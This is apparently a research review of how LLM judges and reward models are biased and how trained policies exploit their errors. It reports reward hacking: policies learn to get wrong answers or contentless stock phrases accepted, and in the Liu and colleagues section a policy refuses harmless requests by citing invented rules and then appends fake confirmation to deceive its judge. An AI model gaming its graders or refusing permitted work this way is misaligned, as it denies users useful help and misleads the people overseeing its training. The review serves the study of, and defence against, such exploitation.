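Familiarity is a likely source of the excess. A text has low perplexity when a language model assigns its tokens high probabilities. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges favoured low-perplexity answers whether or not they had written them. In the crossed panel of Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability of a token from another family. When the team added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of family membership fell by 61%, though some effect remained. They don't claim that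 familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may also differ from other text in other ways.

Changing the style of the answers also reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This result is consistent with both familiarity and self-recognition, the idea that a judge identifies its own text and then favours it. Pombal and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that self-preference is correlated with the ability to identify one's own outputs. But a model is likely to recognise the same features that make a text predictable, so the correlation can't show whether familiarity or self-recognition causes the bias.

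Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels attributing the sets to the judge or another model, several judges gave their own sets higher scores, but mostly because those sets were better or the judge scored all sets generously. After correcting for both, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

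In the next test, the judge's prompt labelled each set as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". Sets with the first label scored about 4.9 on average and sets with the second about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Recognising its own sets would therefore be enough to make a judge favour them, but the judges apparently didn't recognise theirs in the unlabelled test. A developer can avoid the label effect by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

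Having judges write out their reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced excess self-preference in some judges but increased it in Qwen models. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, having judges compare answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average.

### Length and formatting

A longer answer often contains more information, so a preference for long answers is a bias only if the extra text adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The length-bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. The paper measured formatting bias the same way, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in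 markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type).

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance can easily move a score by 0.1, so Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer may not be real. The difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be due to chance. On 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer was cut off before the end, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude can therefore reward extra length when it adds content and ignore it otherwise. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

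Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. Some of this effect could be because markdown is easier to read, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Scalar reward models can be biased towards long answers or short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordy version of the right answer (about 480 words). A model without length bias should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa could hardly tell right from wrong at similar lengths, yet strongly preferred the wordy right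 answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and often chose the short wrong answer over the wordy right one.

Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in reward models by editing the models' internal activations. They averaged the activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap between the wordy and concise versions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. The same method reduced a preference for confident wording over hedged wording. It worked poorly on reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, which apparently doesn't correspond to a single direction. Because of this sensitivity, a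 reward model can favour the style of one family of language models even though it writes no answers itself.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the newer reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was

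reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

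Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Short answers, confident wording and other surface features tend to occur together, and correcting for one can push training towards another. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models, including this one, prefer confident wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, so sounding sure could raise the policy's reward. A more direct explanation is that a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" uses tokens, and a policy under pressure to save tokens will drop it even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score. In either case, a developer who tracked only length would consider the correction a success and miss the shift towards confident wording.

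Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can give identical results whether the correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. These outcomes differ in the kind of answer that the policy writes after training on the corrected reward. Of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed and not replaced by another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two policies on the corrected reward, or selecting the best of many samples with it, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results.

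### Which biases survive the group average

A short derivation shows which of these biases can change what a policy learns. Suppose the judge's score for answer *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *b* + *c*ℓᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the answer's quality, *b* is a bonus that the judge gives to every answer by this policy, ℓᵢ is the answer's length and *c* is the bonus per unit of length. The GRPO advantage is then

*A*ᵢ = [(*q*ᵢ − mean quality) + *c*(ℓᵢ − mean length)] / standard deviation of the scores.

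The equal bonus *b* has disappeared, and it does not change the standard deviation. The length bonus remains wherever the answers differ in length. The table shows an invented group of four answers, with an equal bonus of 1 point and a length bonus of 0.5 points per 100 words.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Advantage, no bias | Advantage, equal bonus | Advantage, length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
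| A | 7 | 200 | +1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 300 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| C | 6 | 500 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| D | 5 | 600 | −1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

With the length bonus, the model learns only from B and C, which are equally good but differ in length. Training no longer reinforces the best answer or discourages the worst.

A tiny bias can have as much effect as a large one when the answers are equally good. If all four had a quality of 6, only the length bonus would separate their scores, and the advantages would be −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. A bonus a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its scale. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that combine accuracy with terms for length or format. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the minor terms determine the advantages, and a wrong answer can earn a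 positive advantage for being short. Versions of GRPO that skip the division still have the bias but don't amplify it.

The equal bonus cancels only if the scale has room to add it in full to every score. On a scale that ends at 9, a bonus of 3 would raise answers A, B and C all to 9 and erase A's lead. The bonus also fails to cancel if the group includes answers from another model, which some methods add.

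In rubric grading, self-preference instead means that the judge passes some criteria that the answer fails. Suppose it wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria and makes no other errors. An answer that meets 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria then has an expected score of 0.86, and one that meets 6 has 0.72. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, but the better answer still scores higher on average. The errors add noise, and they change what the policy learns if they are more common for some kinds of answer than for others.

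An equal bonus does matter when the judge compares each answer with one from another model. Suppose the other model's answer has a quality of 6.5 and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Without a bonus, only answer A wins, and B and C get advantages of −0.58. With a bonus of 1, B and C also win and get +0.58, so training reinforces two answers that are worse than the one they beat. With a bonus of 2, all four win and the policy learns nothing. The relevance term in Meta's factuality reward also rewards answers for beating a reference answer, and its judge is the policy's original model. Self-preference could therefore affect this term if another model wrote the reference answers. Comparisons between two of the policy's answers don't have this problem, because both receive the bonus.

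How self-preference affects training therefore depends on its cause. If a judge recognises the policy's writing and adds the same amount to every answer's score, the bonus cancels when answers are compared. The effect of a label also cancels if every answer carries the same one. A preference for familiar text does not cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more predictable than others.

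A formula that Lamparth and colleagues use shows where such a preference would lead. When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / β).

If the judge adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, the policy doesn't change, because every answer's weight is multiplied by the same factor. But suppose the judge is a copy of the reference model and adds γ times the logarithm of the answer's probability to its score. The first factor, the answer's probability under the reference model, is then raised to the power 1 + γ/β. If γ equals β, an answer that was twice as probable as an equally good alternative becomes four times as probable. The policy would concentrate on its most typical answers, and its judge scores would rise without any gain in quality. Real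 judges don't add exactly this term, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### Experiments that bear on the derivation

The length penalty directly tests the derivation's prediction about length. It is a negative term that differs between answers to the same prompt, and it changed the length of the policy's answers as predicted.

*REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for categories of answers. An answer's advantage splits into its quality relative to its own category and the average reward of that category relative to the group. If one category gets higher rewards on average, GRPO makes it more common. Zou, Feng and colleagues trained a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems, with a second model judging which ideas would work. The share of ideas in the most common category rose from 49.1% to 58.8%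 and then 62.5% as they used more accurate judges, probably because the favoured category did produce larger measured gains. The result confirms that subtracting the group average doesn't remove differences between categories, whether or not they are deserved. The same algebra applies if the categories are bulleted answers and plain prose.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) is the closest test of self-preference. Kim and Choi trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's base model with one change, such as an instruction that it loves elephants, and the reward was the probability the judge assigned to each list. In a paired run, the judge was given a different favourite animal. The policy saw no text from the judge and was never shown the animal's name.

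In 17 of 46 versions of the experiment, the policy's own preference moved towards its judge's animal, relative to the paired run. The two judges' scores were almost the same, and the part that differed made up only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect. When Kim and Choi removed only that part from the reward in two of the versions, the transfer disappeared. A very small difference in how a judge ranks answers to the same prompt can therefore accumulate over 80 training steps. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the shifts often had no measurable effect on the answers the policy gave when asked.

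Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Those judges also had a detectable preference and shifted the policy, but they favoured different lists. A judge from the policy's own family may therefore pass on traits that another judge would not, even if both give the policy the same average score. The experiment doesn't test an equal bonus, but that part of the derivation is simple arithmetic.

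Developers sometimes check for family preference. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training models to act as caregivers, used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the judge for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. It then scored the finished policy again with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how well the two judges agreed. By the derivation, such a check should compare how the judges rank answers to the same prompt, and should include answers from early in training. By the end of training, the policy may write every answer in the style its judge favours, and the rankings would no longer reveal the bias.

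## How policies learn to exploit a judge's errors

A judge's errors do more damage the longer a policy trains on its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with scalar reward models. They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model then provided the reward for a policy, while the gold model scored the same answers without affecting the training.

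The small model's score kept rising as training went on. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

### The over-optimisation curve

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), with *d* = √KL.

*R* is the gain in gold score since the start of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's current answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made each one. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

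| KL | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The gain peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at 2.72 times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. Larger reward models had nearly the same α but a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79, so a modestly better judge lets the policy move much further before the gain starts to shrink. The formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

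Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. If a reward model's errors are random, training partly selects answers that scored well by chance. Quality then improves less than the score does, but it doesn't fall. They expect falls in quality to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, but a reward model that has learned this rule will also apply it to answers that are far too long.

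A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law that also accounts for how much preference data the reward model was trained on. The law closely fits their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model (*R*² of 97% to 99%).

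### Why mistakes on hard prompts count for more

The curve averages over many prompts, but GRPO, as noted earlier, gives a mistaken acceptance more weight the fewer answers in the group the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share *p* of the answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each rejected one −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a group of eight, this gives:

| Accepted answers | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
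|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A false acceptance on a hard prompt, where the judge accepts no other response, has seven times the weight of one on an easy prompt, where the judge accepts seven responses. This ratio doesn't depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses *n* − 1, which gives advantages of 2.47 and 0.35. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation give 0.875 and 0.125.

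Wrong answers also make up a larger share of the answers a judge accepts when the prompt is hard. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 81% are wrong.

A judge's errors do the most harm on problems that the policy cannot solve at all. An exact check rejects all eight answers, so the advantages are zero and the step does no harm. The judge in the example accepts at least one of the eight in 83% of groups, and in those groups training reinforces only wrong answers.

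*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites an analysis showing that GRPO raises a policy's success rate under any yes-or-no reward. GRPO therefore reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of a model's test answers, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training, in which the model wrote only 320 answers, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its test answers, and 2.2% were correct. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so the policy needed little exploration to find wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

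### Small policies against frozen judges

School maths problems have known answers, so researchers can count a judge's errors directly, whereas in the rubric experiments described earlier they had to infer them from other judges' verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of such problems. Eight open models, frozen during training, served as judges. Each judge received a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

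Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, running each two to four times. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers to each of eight problems per step and no KL penalty. Wang designed the study and checked the results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction.

In each pairing, Wang set the judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows the judge's AUC before training and its false-positive rate before and late in training (steps 101 to 150). Onset is the step at which the false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. On 200 held-out problems, the smaller policy began with an accuracy of 0.33 and the larger one with 0.61.

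| Policy | Judge | AUC | False positives, start | False positives, late | Onset (steps) | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 49 | 0.33 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 17 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 23 | 0.30 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 17 | 0.21 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 19 | 0.11 |
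| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 13 | 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 14 | 0.09 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 45 | 0.61 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 23 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 18 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 34 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 17 | 0.43 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers before training and 91% afterwards, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Average accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any pairing. The policies exploited errors that the judges made from the first step, without the measurable initial gain in quality that Gao and colleagues found.

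The answers written during training did become more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, with accuracy rising from 23% to 47% in one case. During training, the policy picks each word at random according to its probability, whereas in the held-out test it always picks the most probable word. In the four pairings that Wang examined, training had mostly made the random picks resemble the most probable ones. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers improved by 23 points in 50 steps, while the answers it gave when always picking the most probable word improved by 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Most of the gain came on problems that the policy could already solve, but a developer watching training accuracy could mistake it for learning.

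Wang then repeated the training with the true answers as the reward and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judges' errors explain why it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained 0.022, too little to distinguish from chance, so its earlier failure to improve may have had nothing to do with the judge. The control had only two runs per policy, too few to establish more than this.

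Most of the exploits were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. Wang and Claude read 220 answers that a judge had accepted but that were counted as wrong. Of these, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. One solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. In nearly all pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. Under the smaller Llama judge, policies also began to phrase their final answers as Llama models often do, which fits the preference for familiar text described earlier.

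### Judge skill or the gap between judge and policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) attributes it to the gap in ability between the two, and argues that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In its baseline experiment, a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on maths problems with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge, and quickly learned to exploit it. The alternative explanation is that only the judge's own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones matters. In that case a developer can test a judge once and keep it, but if the gap matters, a judge that is safe now may stop being safe as the policy improves.

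Weakening the judge while keeping the same policy cannot settle the question, because it lowers the judge's skill and widens the gap at once. Wang therefore compared pairings in which the two explanations make different predictions. He measured a judge's lead over the policy as

log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the policy's accuracy.

The size of a judge's lead over the policy did not determine how soon the policy began to exploit the judge's errors. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. Yet exploitation began after 17 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, compared with 45 with the 7-billion-parameter one, and the smaller judge accepted far more wrong answers late in training. A second comparison, also planned in advance, gave the same result.

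Policies also tended to exploit more skilled judges less. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the share of the gap to 100% that its false-positive rate closed was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance. Larger judges were harder to exploit within each family, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the false-positive rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge closed 37% of the gap, compared with 85% for the OLMo judge of the same size.

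Twelve pairings are too few to decide between the two explanations. Wang measures the gap by rescaling the judge's AUC and subtracting a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC are nearly the same measure, and the difference between their correlations is not statistically clear for either speed or depth. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they contain less independent information than 12 separate experiments would.

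The more important limitation is that the study barely covers judges weaker than the policy, where the gap should matter most. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). It was exploited about as fast and as deeply as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but both judges ended up accepting nearly everything, so a difference in depth would have been hard to see.

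Evidence from larger policies is also limited. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked at nearly the same distance, which favours the judge's skill as the explanation. These results don't show that high accuracy makes a judge safe. None of Wang's judges were trained for the task, and he cites experiments in which policies still exploited more accurate maths verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

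### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same model as policy and judge. Qwen3 models wrote four answers to each GSM8K question, judged them without a reference answer, and were trained with DPO to prefer the ones they had accepted. An exact check, not used in this training, measured their true accuracy. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control where the preferences came from the exact check instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and true accuracy hardly changed. The judge's verdicts, rather than DPO itself, therefore caused the inflated acceptance rate.

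The accuracy of 20% is artificially low, because Zhou made the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy is

(share of wrong answers × false-positive rate) − (share of correct answers × false-negative rate),

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model was allowed to reason, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Like the GRPO calculation above, this points to tasks near the limit of the policy's ability as the dangerous ones.

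Zhou also tested the wrong answers on judges not used in the training. The table gives the share of these answers that the judges accepted in the run with the least transfer.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| One judge from each family, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

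Wang found less transfer between model families than Zhou did, but the two studies are compatible. Errors that Wang's policies learned to exploit in the two larger Qwen judges closed 7% to 36% of the gap between a Llama judge's starting acceptance rate and 100%. On the same scale, Zhou's results are 17% for Llama and 65% for Gemma, so transfer seems to depend heavily on which judge grades the answers.

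Requiring all three judges to agree during training did not stop the policy from exploiting their errors. By the end of training, they unanimously accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the three, accepted 85%, up from 56%, so the policy had evidently learned to exploit errors that the judges share.

Changing the order in which the judge worked made a much bigger difference. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer both times, so evidently it could solve the problems, but that answer influenced its calculation. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness in the small test by Zheng and colleagues described at the start.

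When the reward came from a judge that solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer, false positives stayed at zero, but accuracy stayed flat. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be compared with the judge's own. On programming tasks, solving the problem first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The method also doesn't suit biographies or advice, which have no single answer to compare.

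Exploitation also depends on chance. Zhou ran the self-play with Gemma-3-12B five times. The false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. A single training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Accepting replies without content

A policy can mislead a judge even when the judge has the correct answer and only needs to compare the reply with it, though this should be much harder. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked these replies correct even though it had a reference answer for every question.

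They then tested ten such empty replies on five sets of questions. Some replies were stock phrases, and others were just punctuation or a blank. The table shows how often judges accepted them on a mixed set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average over ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
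| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The large Qwen model was far easier to mislead than the small one, whereas Wang found the reverse within model families. A judge's resistance to plausible wrong solutions is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to empty ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the question itself and outputs "yes" because its own solution matches the reference, even though the policy has not answered.

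Ordinary validation would not have revealed this weakness. Multi-sub RM, a model trained specifically as a judge, reached a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o on normal answers, tied for the highest of the judges tested. But it accepted a blank reply 11.5% of the time on a set of open-ended questions. People rarely write blank replies, so a sample of normal answers contains none.

A reply that the judge accepts on any prompt is especially damaging in training. On a hard prompt, it may be the only reply the judge accepts, which gives it the maximum advantage, and the policy can then reuse it on every other prompt. But the policy first has to produce the reply by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to forecast which flaws a policy will find.

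### Outputs that deceive the gold-standard judge

All these experiments could detect exploitation because the questions had known answers. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, studied open-ended requests, where the best available check was another model. They used gpt-oss-120b as their gold-standard judge and trained Qwen3 judges to imitate it. They then used the Qwen3 judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score those policies.

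With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the gold-standard score rose and then dropped, much as Gao and colleagues had found. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With judges that reasoned first, the gold-standard score kept rising and ended very high. The difference was not a matter of how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers:

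| Training judge | Agreement (alpha) | Final gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.85 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | High |

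Much of the policy's high scoring came from deception. The team read more than 100 answers from the policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests by citing a rule it had invented for each one, then added text that seemed to come from outside the answer and confirmed that the refusal was right. The gold-standard judge gave full marks to a refusal to write a short essay about good habits. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and further changes aimed at this strategy did not stop it.

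Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are better at producing policies that the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, rates highly. These policies do score highly, but their answers are useless to a user. The pattern in the table suggests a reason. The judges that led to high scores had copied the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and probably its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to mislead one of them could also mislead the gold-standard judge. Policies trained with the other judges may have scored low partly because they had found errors that the gold-standard judge did not share.

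The deception also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on them, almost level with o3. The pairwise version added invented requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the competing answer did not. The two Qwen policies trained with the same kind of single-answer judge scored much lower on the benchmark, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

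Gao and colleagues' curve doesn't account for models that deliberately manipulate a reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that the curve might fail once models could. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge without intending to, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the policies had by then come across a strategy that worked. Wang's runs used much smaller batches and ended after 150 to 250 steps, so the ordinary arithmetic slips he found may belong to an earlier stage of the same process.

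## Predicting and limiting exploitation of the judge

Training reinforces a flawed answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so policies never exploit many of a judge's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, uses this fact to forecast before training which flaw a policy will exploit first:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

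Exposure is the number of flawed answers per step that would earn a reward at the start of training. The table shows two flaws in a run with 256 answers per step. The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, sees the correct answer to each maths problem. The table uses the judge's real acceptance rates, but the share of answers with each flaw is invented.

| Flaw | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
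|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that "advanced algorithms" found the answer correct | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Says that theorems prove the answer correct, but gives no proof | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The policy earns rewards for the "advanced algorithms" claim more than twice as fast as for the missing proof, so training should reinforce that claim first, and it did in both runs with this pair of flaws. A test of the judge alone would rate the missing proof as the greater danger. A test of the policy alone can also mislead. In two other runs, the policy first exploited a flaw that it wrote slightly less often than another but that the judge accepted three times as often.

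### How well the forecasts held

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with seven judges and looked for 14 known flaws, such as a reply consisting only of "{". The original policy almost never wrote such replies (19 in 174,760 answers), so the team first fine-tuned it on correct answers mixed with flawed ones at set rates. Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was first in 6 of them, and the flaw that the policy wrote most often was first in 2.

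With four of the judges, policies never exploited a flaw whose exposure was below 1.92. The team then applied this cutoff to the other three judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs. Exposure also identified the first flaw the policy exploited in all five runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in three.

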